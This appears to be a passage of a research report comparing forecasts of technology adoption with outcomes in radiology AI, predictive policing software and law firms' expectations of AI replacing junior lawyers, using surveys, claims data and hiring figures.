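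The second figure comes from a news article that the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed on his blog. As quoted in Gelman (2021), *ai-promised-to-revolutionize-radiology-but-so-far-its-failing*, the article reported that 34% of the AI tools in use were for interpreting images and that only about 11% of radiologists used AI that way. The 11% seems to come from multiplying 34% by the third of radiologists who used AI, which treats a share of tools as a share of people. If ten radiologists each use three AI tools, one of them for interpreting images, then a third of the tools interpret images but all ten radiologists use AI for interpretation.

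Ridley's breakdown allows a better estimate. Interpretation made up 52% of the uses that radiologists reported. The categories add up to 100%, so they are shares of uses rather than of users. If each user counted interpretation only once, at least 52% of users interpreted images with AI, or 17% of those who answered the question and 14% of everyone who took the survey. Some users may have counted older breast-imaging software as AI, which would lower the figure again.

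About 20% of the radiologists who did not use AI planned to buy it within one to five years, and 72% had no plans to. The planned buyers were about 13% of all respondents (0.2 × 66.5%). Together with the 33.5% who already used AI, this implied that 47% would be using it by spring 2025. Among non-users, 80% saw no benefit in the technology.

The closest later figure is the 47% for breast radiologists. At face value, it gives a ratio of about 1, but the match is partly luck. Breast imaging was already the leading area for AI interpretation in 2020, so breast radiologists were probably ahead of other radiologists. But the 47% excludes any AI they use for purposes other than detecting breast cancer.

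If AI of any kind counts, use has almost certainly passed what radiologists planned in 2020. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that more than 80% of US doctors used AI at work in early 2026, double the share in 2023. That figure covers all specialties, and most of the use was for writing notes and summarising documents or research. In 2020, radiologists were asked about their plans for radiology tools, not for writing software.

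American radiologists and the hospital managers who buy for them both forecast slow growth in AI use, unlike the customer service managers of 2018. In a September 2022 survey answered mostly by chief medical officers, about 26% of hospitals used at least one AI imaging tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (Pew Charitable Trusts, *AI Landscape Analysis Weighted Topline*, 2025). Only about 9% planned to add one in the next two years, and some of those hospitals already used others.

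### Geoffrey Hinton's forecast

The best-known forecast about radiology came from an outsider. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

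The five years ended in late 2021 and the ten in late 2026. As a forecast about staffing, Hinton's prediction was wrong on both dates. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's prediction has done better as a forecast about images alone. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared screening by radiologists using AI with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and the pairs without it detected 73.8%, according to Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work, ecancer reported that month. Hinton predicted that AI would work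 alone, which the trial did not test. The software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk, where most of the cancers were found.

Radiologists had forecast this arrangement fairly well. *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) reports the views of radiologists and trainees in 54 countries, collected between April and July 2019. Nearly four-fifths expected AI to become a second reader, and 47% expected it to replace radiologists in part. Between 1% and 3% expected full replacement (the paper gives two different counts). On timing, 35% expected noticeable effects within five years, 47% in five to ten years and 14% later.

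The respondents who knew most about AI came closest to Hinton's view. The odds of expecting change within five years were about five times as high among those with advanced knowledge of AI as among those with none, and the odds of expecting partial replacement were about four times as high. The survey links knowledge of AI to bolder forecasts but does not show that it made them more accurate.

### Devices and insurance claims

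According to the account Gelman quotes, the FDA approved its first AI algorithm for medical imaging in the same year Hinton made his statement. By 2021 there were more than 80. A later count in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* found 952 devices with AI, 723 of them for radiology. Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, puts the total above 1,200, about 81% for radiology.

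Clearance only allows a supplier to sell a device. In the 2020 survey, radiologists were using 40 of the 80 or more cleared algorithms, plus 27 that hospitals had built themselves. Insurance claims reflect actual use better than clearances do, but they include only AI services with their own billing code.

| AI services in US insurance claims | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' claims to Medicare (Morton) | 1,507 | 53,586 |
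| Of these, claims that Medicare paid (Morton) | 424 | 17,014 |
| Claims for privately insured adults (Zhang and colleagues) | 335 | 6,939 |

Claims for the AI services to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65, grew 36-fold in five years, but from almost nothing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found that only 8,272 of 16 million privately insured patients, or about one in 1,900, had received one of the services over the whole period. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* gives a higher Medicare total for 2023, 157,956, but that figure covers every kind of doctor, and a Mayo Clinic trial of AI for heart tracings probably inflated it.

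The surveys and the claims data can both be right, because a radiologist who uses a free tool to flag lung nodules counts as a user in a survey but never appears in the claims. Neither source gives the share of scans that AI helps to read, which is the measure of adoption that matters most for jobs.

### Posts, pay and vacancies

The number of radiologists working in the US rose by about 7% between 2015 and 2019, according to the article Gelman quotes. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, but US prices rose by about a third over the same years, so the real increase was closer to 10%.

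Hospitals also forecast demand for radiologists when they fund training posts. Training takes about five years after medical school, so a hospital that adds a post in 2025 expects to need the doctor in 2030 and long after. Managers have kept funding these posts every year since 2016, when Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. So far their forecast has been right, and a hospital that had followed his advice would have run short of new radiologists just as the shortage grew.

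Britain is also short of radiologists, by 30% according to the Royal College of Radiologists' 2023 workforce census. The college represents radiologists, so it has an interest in a high figure, and it measures the shortfall against the staffing it thinks necessary rather than by counting unfilled posts.

The share of radiologists who expect AI to take jobs has stayed at about a quarter or slightly more. It was 23% in the European survey of 2018 and 28% in 2024. In *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Goyal, Sakhi and colleagues, 2024), 28% of 404 Indian radiologists and trainees surveyed in mid-2024 were concerned that AI would take over radiologists' jobs within ten years. In *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, 30% of 3,666 trainees agreed that AI would reduce demand for radiologists. The majority,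 who did not expect these losses, have been right so far. The third of European radiologists who in 2018 expected more jobs were less clearly right, because the question was about the effect of AI, and jobs grew mainly for other reasons.

### Why jobs did not shrink

Hinton's argument that people should stop training radiologists because AI reads images better also depended on reading images being most of the job, hospitals letting AI do it alone, and the number of scans not rising much.

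Most tools do one small task, such as finding a blood clot in the lungs or measuring a bone, so radiologists must still look at the rest of the scan. They must also check whatever the tool finds. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for medical AI and is a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that this checking means detection and triage algorithms can slow radiologists down in some ways. Becker and colleagues cite an analysis of published studies in which AI reduced workload in 4% of cases and increased it in 48%.

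Reading images is also a smaller part of the job than outsiders tend to assume. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If an AI tool halved the reading time for one scan in five, it would save 3.6% of a radiologist's working time (0.36 × 0.2 × 0.5). Growth of 3% a year in the number of scans, and the work that goes with them, would cancel that saving in about 15 months.

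Siddiqui's *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (2026) describes growing scan volumes and a continuing staff shortage, though as an AI supplier he has a reason to stress both. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), an article about a company that sells healthcare data, says the shortage is leading hospitals to buy AI to add capacity, not to replace radiologists. The shortage therefore encourages hospitals to buy the software while protecting existing staff, contrary to the usual expectation that automation replaces workers.

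Liability keeps a doctor in the process, because a doctor who is responsible for mistakes has good reason to look at the scan. In 2024, 45% of European respondents expected radiologists alone to take legal responsibility for what an AI system produces, up from 41% in 2018, and only 12% expected the developers to. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include medical devices. In the American survey of 2020, about 95% of radiologists who used AI would not have trusted it to run without supervision.

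Payment rules determine which tools spread, sometimes regardless of whether the tools work. In 2001 Medicare began paying for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and its use grew even though large studies found no gain in accuracy, according to *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026). Imaging Technology News, citing MedScout data, reports that AI that measures fatty deposits in the heart's arteries went from 1.9% of heart CT claims in late 2025 to 7.1% in the second quarter of 2026, after private insurers began to cover it in October 2025 and it received a permanent billing code in January 2026. Payment rules can also hold AI back. In 2023 Medicare refused about 68% of radiologists' AI claims.

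Cost turned out to be a bigger obstacle than radiologists had expected. In Huisman and colleagues' 2019 survey, 62% of respondents named legal and ethical issues as a likely obstacle, 57% lack of knowledge, and 38% the cost of the software. When the European Society of Radiology asked about barriers in 2024, the most common answer was cost or lack of budget (50%), ahead of legal issues (44%). Cost was also the top barrier for American hospital managers in 2022 (65% called it a major barrier) and for the breast radiologists in the 2026 study (53%). Doctors rarely see the budget, which may be why they underrated cost.

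### Is radiology a special case?

People who expect AI to replace workers in other fields can argue that radiology is weak evidence against them. The law protects doctors' work, demand for scans always seems to grow, and radiologists take years to train. Few other jobs have all these protections. Customer service has none of them, and some employers there have already cut staff because of AI. Radiology is also an unrepresentative example of job forecasts, because people cite it so often for the failure of Hinton's famous prediction.

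The argument is strong on jobs but weaker on forecasting. Hinton picked radiology because it looked easy to automate. The images were already digital, hospitals had millions of them with doctors' reports attached, and the task seemed well defined. Radiologists knew about the checking, the legal responsibility and their other daily work, and few expected to be fully replaced. Practitioners in a less protected field would know the same kinds of facts about their own work, even if those facts pointed to more job losses.

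Radiologists' protection from automation also differs between countries. In the US, a radiologist often earns a fee for each reading and loses it if software takes over. Danish hospital doctors receive a salary based on their hours, so software that reports on normal chest X-rays would not directly reduce their income. Researchers have tested such software on past scans from Danish public hospitals to see how much work it could save. If hospitals there let it report without a doctor, Denmark could be the first country where AI replaces part of a radiologist's job.

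## Policing: predictive software that was adopted, overcounted and dropped

The research organisation CNA (2020) distinguishes two kinds of predictive policing software. Place-based software uses past crime reports to mark the small areas where the next burglary or car theft is most likely, so that patrols can go there. Person-based software scores individuals, mainly from police records, on their risk of shooting someone or being shot.

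The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, its makers applied a model of earthquake aftershocks to map boxes about 500 feet across. When Atlanta's police tried it in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8% and 9% there and rose in the other zones, so the department extended it to the whole city. In 2015, Police Magazine's *Predictive Policing* reported that experts thought the police had barely begun to use what the technology could do.

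Police managers' forecasts are unusually hard to check because estimates of how many departments used the software varied widely. In surveys from 2011 to 2014, the share ranged from 4% to 70%.

### The 70% figure

The Police Executive Research Forum, a research and membership organisation for police chiefs, surveyed police agencies in March 2011. According to its report *How Are Innovations in Technology Transforming Policing?* (2012), 70% already used predictive policing and 90% planned to increase their use over the next five years. The respondents were managers and buyers describing their own agencies, so they should have known the answer.

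But the survey defined predictive policing as "the advanced use of information/technology to predict and prevent crime". A department that mapped its crime reports and sent extra patrols to the worst streets could fairly say yes, and many seem to have done so. Of the 69 agencies that the Forum counted as users, 24 mentioned crime-mapping software and 15 mentioned sorting historical data to decide where to send resources. A map of past burglaries doesn't predict the next one unless someone uses it to guess where that will be. The figure of 69 is also puzzling, because only slightly more than 70 agencies replied, and 70% of them would be about 50.

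The agencies that responded had volunteered to take part, and most were big. They had 949 officers on average, whereas about 70% of American police agencies have fewer than 25. The charitable foundation of Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to the police, paid for the report.

The 70% figure soon circulated without its definition. The US Justice Department library's abstract of the Police Executive Research Forum report leaves the definition out. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that opposes much police surveillance, cited the figure in *Law enforcement survey results show increasing reliance on advanced technologies* as evidence that police were relying more and more on such tools. Both supporters and critics of the software had reasons to believe that it was widespread.

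The 90% includes agencies that already used predictive policing and planned to do more of it, so it does not measure only plans to adopt. The figure implies that at least 90% of these agencies expected to be using predictive policing in March 2016.

### The national survey of 2014

In 2014 the Forum and RTI International, a research institute, ran a much better survey. They sampled from a directory of 15,847 agencies, included every agency with at least 250 officers, and weighted the answers to represent the whole country. The response rate was 60.5%, and 749 agencies gave usable answers. Strom (2016), in *Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy*, reports that 4% of all agencies and 28% of those with at least 250 officers had used predictive analytics software in the previous two years.

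Survey answers about licence plate readers help explain the fall from 70% to 4%. These cameras check the number plates of passing cars against a list, and a police chief is unlikely to be mistaken about whether the department has any. In the Forum's 2011 survey, 71% of agencies had them. In 2014, 70% of large agencies did, but only 20% of all agencies. The 2011 sample therefore looks much like the large agencies of 2014, so its 70% for predictive policing should be compared with their 28%. Most of that 42-point gap probably comes from the definition of predictive policing, since 81% of large agencies used mapping software, which a looser definition could include. The remaining 24 points, from 28% to 4%, come from including small departments. The split is rough because the surveys were three years apart.

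Managers expected use of the software to grow rapidly. Another 22% of large agencies and 15% of all agencies planned to obtain and use it within two years, which implied that 50% of large agencies and 19% of all agencies would be using it by mid-2016.

The 19% overstates even what managers planned, because Strom did not weight the answers about plans. Large agencies gave 302 of the 749 replies but make up only 4% of American agencies. If 22% of them planned to buy, about 10% of the smaller ones must have too, since (15 − 0.40 × 22) / 0.60 ≈ 10. Weighting the two groups by their actual shares of agencies gives a planned share of about 11% and a national forecast of 15%.

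Many of these plans were probably loose. Strom concluded from the survey and from visits to 22 agencies that police departments often buy technology without a long-term plan.

### Later counts

Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, reviewed the 50 largest American police forces in 2016. At least 20 of them (40%) had used predictive policing, and 11 more were exploring it. If 40% of all large agencies had used it, the conversion ratio would have been (40 − 28) / 22 ≈ 0.55. The true ratio was probably lower, because the largest forces tend to buy such software first, but it could have been higher because Upturn's count was a minimum.

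Wynyard, which sold crime-analysis software, surveyed police chiefs, federal investigators and analysts about such software two years in a row. Police Magazine's *Survey Results Suggest Limited Budgets Slow Law Enforcement's Adoption of Crime-Fighting Software* (2014) reports that 35% of nearly 300 respondents used it. Police Magazine's *Survey* (2015) reports that 34% of nearly 450 respondents did, and that 93% expected it to become more widely used in the near future.

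The 93% is the share of respondents who expected any growth in use, whether to 36% or to 90%. They were forecasting for the whole sector, whose budgets they did not control, and 66% blamed a lack of budget for slow adoption. Over the one year that can be checked, a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. Wynyard went into administration in October 2016.

The most recent count covers only Michigan. In 2024 the University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) asked local governments there about the police who served them. Local officials are indirect buyers, since some of them pay a county sheriff for policing. CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools* reports that 2% believed their police already used such tools, 17% thought it likely in the near future, 30% thought it unlikely and 51% did not know. In places with more than 30,000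 residents, 7% reported use and 26% thought it likely.

| Survey | Who answered | Use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, Police Executive Research Forum | Just over 70 agencies, mostly large | 70% | 90% plan to expand within five years |
| 2014, Strom | 749 agencies | 4% | 15% plan to start within two years (unweighted) |
| 2014, Strom | The 302 large agencies among them | 28% | 22% plan to start within two years |
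| 2014, Wynyard (Police Magazine) | Nearly 300 individuals | 35% | None reported |
| 2015, Wynyard (Police Magazine) | Nearly 450 individuals | 34% | 93% foresee wider use |
| 2016, Upturn | Review of the 50 largest forces | At least 40% have used it | 22% more exploring it |
| 2024, CLOSUP | Michigan local governments | 2% | 17% think it likely |

If every Michigan government that thought it would likely adopt the tools did so, 19% would have them, the same share as in the unweighted American forecast for 2016. The two surveys asked different people, and half of the Michigan officials did not know, but the results show no sign that small departments moved closer to using the software in ten years.

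### What the federal surveys measured

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics did not ask about predictive policing in its 2016 survey, the main federal survey of law enforcement agencies. It sent the questionnaire to a nationally representative sample of 3,499 agencies, according to *Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS), 2016* (2020). The nearest question was whether agencies used computers for crime analysis, "including crime mapping or hotspot identification", which is roughly the broad definition that produced the 70%. The plans that managers reported in 2011 and 2014 both fell due in 2016, so that was the one year in which the survey could have tested them on time.

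The question appeared in the next round, the *2020 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) Survey*, in which the Bureau of Justice Statistics asked agencies whether they used data for predictive policing, defined as using computer models to predict where crime will occur. That definition is much stricter than the Forum's and leaves out software that scores people. The survey recorded use on 31 December 2020, by which time several well-known users had stopped, so a "no" could come from a department that had never bought the software or from one that had used it for eight years.

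The 2020 results also depend on whether offices or deputies are counted, just as the rate of AI use in American business depended on whether firms or workers were counted. *Sheriffs' Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) reports that 28% of sheriffs' offices used data for hot spot analysis, which identifies the places with the most crime, but those offices employed 62% of all deputies.

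### Crime mapping in the 1990s

Police surveys had already produced the same confusion over crime-mapping software, which plots reported crimes on a computerised map. Strom collected the figures. In 1995 the International Association of Chiefs of Police polled 280 agencies, many of them unusually keen users of computers, and found that 30% regularly used mapping software. Later in the decade the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, surveyed 2,004 agencies and found that 13% used it.

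Agency size alone could explain the difference. In the second survey, 36% of agencies with at least 100 officers used mapping, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At those rates, a survey would put usage at 30% if the larger agencies made up 82% of respondents, and at 13% if they made up 30% of respondents. Only about 9% of agencies in the 2012 directory that Strom used were that large. That would put usage across all agencies at about 6%, so even the 13% was probably twice the true figure.

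In the second survey, 20% of the agencies that did not use mapping planned to buy it within the next year. They made up 17% of all respondents (0.20 × 87), so if they had all done so, use would have risen from 13% to 30% by about 1999. In 2003 the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that nearly 18% of agencies used computers for crime mapping. At face value, the conversion ratio was (18 − 13) / 17 ≈ 0.3 after four or five years, although the agencies had planned to buy within one. If true use in the late 1990s was nearer 6%, the rise was larger and so was the ratio.

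By 2014, 31% of agencies used mapping software. The managers who implied 30% were therefore right about the level, but their date was at least four and perhaps as many as fifteen years too early. The radiologists' 2018 plans followed a similar pattern, although the radiologists had not given a date.

### Departments that stopped

Strom cites work by Chamard (2002), who found that 48% of smaller agencies had stopped using crime mapping within a two-year period, compared with 2.7% of larger ones. The 48% must be a share of the small agencies that had used it, since so few did. Departments gave it up because of technical trouble, a lack of staff or money for training, difficulty connecting it to their other systems, and disappointment with the results.

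Forecasts usually leave out departments that stop. In 2014 Strom's survey asked agencies whether they planned to get each technology they lacked, but a department with the software in 2014 might not have it in 2016. The conversion ratio depends on both groups:

c = (N − D) / P

N is the share of agencies that start using the technology, D is the share that stop, and P is the planned share. Suppose 20 of 100 departments use some software and another 20 plan to buy it. If 12 of the original users stop, use rises from 20 to 28 and the ratio is (20 − 12) / 20 = 0.4, even if all 20 planned purchases go ahead. Surveys of past use have the opposite problem, because they overstate current use by counting departments that have stopped. Strom counted any agency that had used the software in the previous two years, and Upturn counted any force that had ever used it. One agency that reported having licence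 plate readers in Strom's survey had recently switched them off.

Three of the best-known users of predictive policing dropped it within eight months of each other.

In November 2019, Chicago's police stopped using a list that scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. In a January 2020 report on the decision, the city's inspector general found that the scores were unreliable, that officers had not been properly trained to use them, and that arrests could count against people who had never been convicted.

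In April 2019, Los Angeles ended a programme that scored individuals, after a critical review by the police commission's inspector general. In April 2020 it also stopped using PredPol, which its officers had helped to create. The police chief, Michel Moore, cited the pandemic's effect on the budget, though local campaigners had opposed the software for years as unfair to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

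In 2011, Santa Cruz, California, became one of the first cities to try PredPol. A new police chief suspended it in 2017, and in June 2020 the city council banned predictive policing because of the risk of racial bias.

If the Forum had checked its five-year forecast in 2016, all three cities would have counted as users, but five years later none would have. An inspector general, a council and whoever set the budget brought about the change, and a police manager filling in a survey in 2011 could hardly have known what they would do.

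The software was also easy to drop because few people had measured whether it worked. *Policing by algorithm* (Lipton, 2020) reports that none of more than 50 agencies surveyed said they had examined whether the software was effective. The Markup (2021) found few independent studies, because the companies had not released their raw data. The best-known one, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in 2016, fed drug crime records from Oakland, California, into PredPol's published algorithm. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. PredPol's defenders could point out that the company did not use drug crimes this way, but a department with no results of its own had little evidence to show a sceptical council.

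Other departments bought the software and hardly used it. A police captain in Plainfield, New Jersey, told journalists in 2023 that his department had dropped PredPol for that reason. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of that year, and SoundThinking, a competitor, hired its engineers.

Some of the decline may be only a change of name. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) reports that the organisers of a 2024 workshop could not find a precise definition of predictive policing and noted that people often avoid the term even when it fits. Police now tend to speak of "data-driven" policing. A survey that uses the old name will miss some predictive tools, whereas the 2011 survey included too many.

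### Body cameras and drones

In the same 2014 survey, police managers predicted the adoption of body cameras more accurately. Cameras were already in use at 33% of agencies, and another 15% planned to get them within two years, which implied 48% by 2016. Federal statisticians found that 47% of general-purpose police agencies had acquired them by then, so the actual increase was about 0.9 times the planned one. This slightly overstates the managers' accuracy, because the 15% was unweighted and some agencies that had acquired cameras had not yet issued them to officers.

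Large agencies greatly underestimated their adoption of body cameras. Their survey answers implied that 42% would have them by 2016, but 80% of police departments with at least 500 officers had acquired them by then. The survey's last reminder calls went out in July 2014, the month before a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager. Large protests followed, and in December President Obama proposed that the federal government pay half the cost of cameras for local police.

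Respondents to the 2015 Wynyard survey would rather have spent money on crime-fighting software than on body cameras. Yet the share of sheriffs' offices with body cameras rose from 39% in 2016 to 65% in 2020, according to Brooks. The preferences of officers and analysts mattered less than what the public and politicians were willing to pay for.

Drones also spread at least as fast as managers had planned. In 2014 almost no agencies used them, and 7% planned to within two years. At that pace, about 23% would have used them by the end of 2020. By then, 29% of sheriffs' offices had cameras on drones, including 66% of those with at least 500 deputies. New federal rules in August 2016 had made small drones much easier to fly legally. The comparison is loose because the 2014 figures cover all police agencies and the 2020 figures only sheriffs' offices, but it does not support the idea that police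 managers always expect too much.

### Forecasts since 2024

Recent forecasts by police leaders are vaguer than those of 2011. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the full record of the 2024 workshop, quotes two former police chiefs. Jim Bueermann predicted that some forms of predictive tools, under new names, could soon become standard police technology. Philip Lukens thought AI would probably become part of police technology generally. Neither gave a date or a share of departments, so nobody will be able to measure the accuracy of their forecasts.

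In the Forum's 2011 survey, 45% of agencies planned to increase their use of facial recognition within five years. Whether the forecast came true depends heavily on what counts as use. In 2016 researchers at Georgetown University estimated that more than a quarter of American police agencies could run a face search on their own system or through another agency's. That estimate measures access, so it would include a department that asks the state police for one search a year. The federal questionnaires of 2016 and 2020 used a stricter measure, regular use. Santa Cruz banned facial recognition in the same vote as predictive policing, so a city may also stop its police from using the technology after they have it.

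Software that writes police reports is newer than predictive software. In 2024 Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras, began selling a tool that drafts a report from a camera's audio recording. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, suggested that it could free up a quarter of an officer's time. But in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers with AI help finished their reports no faster than officers without it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Axon's tool for about three months and decided not to buy it because it hadn't saved significant time. Both tests used early versions, and newer models may do better, but Smith's estimate is a supplier's forecast and deserves caution.

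AI use is still low among small departments. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing* describes most small and medium-sized agencies as just starting out with AI and moving cautiously. In Police Magazine's *POLICE Survey*, only 12% of respondents knew that their agency used AI-enhanced tools.

That 12% is probably too low, for the opposite reason that the 70% figure from 2011 was too high. The National Policing Institute counts licence plate readers and gunshot detectors as early examples of AI in policing, and respondents to the magazine's survey named plate readers among their most important technologies. A fifth of all agencies already had plate readers in 2014, so some of the officers who said they knew of no AI at work were presumably using it on every shift.

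## Law: managing partners' forecasts that AI would replace junior lawyers

The best-known forecasts in law are about whom AI would replace, and they come from managing partners, the lawyers who run firms and decide how many people to hire. In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer beat two former champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. That spring the consulting firm Altman Weil surveyed the managing partners and chairs of American firms with 50 or more lawyers. It asked whether they could "envision a legal 'Watson' replacing any timekeepers" in their own firm in the next 5 to 10 years. Timekeepers are the partners, associates (lawyers the firm employs) and paralegals (non-lawyers who do legal work) whose hours a firm bills to clients.

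Altman Weil's *2011 Law Firms in Transition* (2011) reports that 240 of 805 firms took part, but the percentages for this question are consistent with only about 200 answers. Altman Weil's *Law Firms in Transition 2015* (2015) reports that the consultants asked it again in March and April 2015, when 320 of 797 firms replied. Slaw's *Law Firms [Slowly] in Transition* (2015), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, lists the later answers in full.

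| Could envision AI replacing | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 35% | 47% |
| First-year associates | 23% | 35% |
| Second- and third-year associates | 14% | 19% |
| Fourth- to sixth-year associates | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Service partners | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Yes, but not in 5 to 10 years | 4.5% | 38% |
| Computers will never replace human practitioners | 46% | 20% |

Leaders could choose several answers, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The biggest change was in timing. The share answering "never" fell by 26 percentage points and the share answering "not in 5 to 10 years" rose by about 34, while the share choosing first-year associates rose by 12. Some of the change may be because different firms answered the second time.

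Leaders of larger firms were more likely to say they could imagine AI replacing first-year associates. In 2011, 15% of leaders at firms with 50 to 99 lawyers said so, compared with 30% at firms with 100 to 249. The figure was 50% at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, but only six of those firms answered.

### What the answers can be scored on

The question asked leaders only what they could envision, but ABA Journal's *Will newbie associates be replaced by Watson?* reported the 2015 results as showing that more leaders "believe" first-year associates could be replaced. Other legal publications also took the results at face value.

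Moody (2015), writing for the careers company Vault, objected that "replacing any" first-year associates could also mean hiring fewer of them. Leaders who expected software to take over some routine work would then have given the same answer as those who expected to stop hiring graduates. Moody also noted that twice as many leaders could envision replacing service partners, who mostly work for clients that other partners bring in, as could envision replacing associates with four to six years' experience. This would be odd if the respondents had thought about which work was easiest to automate. Peter Kalis, who chaired the firm K&L Gates, explained the results more simply, saying that "One-hundred percent of law firm leaders don't know anything about AI."

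The leaders gave no probabilities or numbers of jobs, so their answers have no error in percentage points and no conversion ratio. The answers can still be checked for direction, although an answer of "never" can only be proved wrong. If leaders meant that their firms would stop hiring first-year associates, between a quarter and a third of larger firms should have had none by the deadline. If they meant only that their firms would hire fewer, the test is weaker, because nobody knows how many graduates the firms would have hired without AI.

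### Hiring by 2021 and 2025

The ten years ended in spring 2021 for the first survey and in spring 2025 for the second. According to the law professor Jerome Organ's *Continuing Strong Employment Outcomes for the Class of 2025*, nearly 25,000 American law graduates in the class of 2014 found full-time, long-term jobs that require a law licence. The number stayed between about 22,800 and 24,500 for the next six classes, then rose to 26,500 for the class of 2021 and to about 31,500 for the class of 2024, the highest ever.

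Large firms, whose leaders had been most ready to imagine AI replacing junior lawyers, increased their hiring most. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired just over 3,950 graduates from the class of 2014 and 6,588 from the class of 2025, a rise of 67% (Gray and Taylor, 2026). Mergers may explain part of the increase, since they push some firms past 500 lawyers. The figures come from *Jobs & JDs*, published by the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), an association of legal careers staff.

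The number of paralegals, whom leaders thought easiest to replace, also grew. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 256,000 paralegals and legal assistants across all employers in 2010 and about 366,000 in 2023.

Law graduates' employment rate also rose, from 85.6% for the class of 2011 to a record 93.4% for the class of 2024 (Gray, Taylor and Poulis, 2025, *Preview of the Class of 2024 Employment and Salary Outcomes*). These figures exaggerate the improvement because the class of 2011 graduated into the slump after the financial crisis, law schools later cut their intake, and from the class of 2014 NALP counted jobs ten months after graduation instead of nine. The class of 2024 also found nearly 1,800 fewer jobs of all kinds than the class of 2007 (ABA Journal, *Record-setting employment rate for class of 2024 law grads comes with asterisk*).

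Organ thinks the most likely reason for the growth in lawyers' jobs is that the large generation who joined the profession around 1980 is retiring. AI could therefore have reduced the need for junior lawyers without reducing the totals. Some evidence suggests that technology did remove some junior work. In a 2017 Altman Weil survey, 49% of firms with 50 or more lawyers said they were using technology to replace human resources, according to LawNext (2017), a legal technology news site. Gray and Taylor attribute a dip in law firm hiring in 2015 partly to technological advances. Leaders who meant that their own firms would need somewhat fewer junior lawyers may have been right.

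The 23% and 35% figures were far too high as forecasts that firms would stop hiring first-year associates, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer. The leaders who answered "not in 5 to 10 years" have been right so far. Bill Voge, then chair of Latham & Watkins, has also been right so far. He told reporters in 2015 that the firm would always have first-year associates because they were its future partners.

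### How many lawyers used AI

For most of those years, few lawyers used AI even as a tool, let alone to replace jobs. LawNext reported that 7.5% of firms with 50 or more lawyers used legal AI tools in 2017 and another 29% were beginning to explore them. MyCase, a software supplier, reported in *Lawyers Slowly Adopting Artificial Intelligence Legal Software* that 8% of lawyers said their firms used AI and 9% said they were seriously considering buying it. These figures appear to come from the American Bar Association's 2019 survey. Riddle's *Tidal Wave* gives the association's 2020 figure for AI use as 7%, so the conversion ratio after one year was slightly below zero. After four years it was about 0.3.

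These surveys probably missed some AI use. Bloomberg Law's *AI Tech Use Is Common, But Do Lawyers Understand It?* (2020) reported that most respondents used tools that probably contained AI, but only a third knew that their organisation used AI. Some police officers likewise overlook the AI in their plate readers.

In 2023 lawyers' plans began to look too low. The American Bar Association found that 10.9% of the lawyers who answered that year used AI tools and 9.8% were seriously considering buying them. In 2024, 30% used them, according to LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). The conversion ratio was:

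(30 − 10.9) / 9.8 ≈ 1.9

Within a year, AI use rose by nearly twice as much as the lawyers' answers implied. However, the share of respondents who either did not know whether their firm used AI or did not know enough about AI to answer fell from 58.8% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. That drop of 19 points is the same size as the rise in use, so some of the new users may have been lawyers who had just found out what their firms already had. Among those who could answer, use rose from 26% to 50%, which almost exactly matched the 24% who had been seriously considering a purchase. "Seriously considering" is also weaker than a plan and has no deadline.

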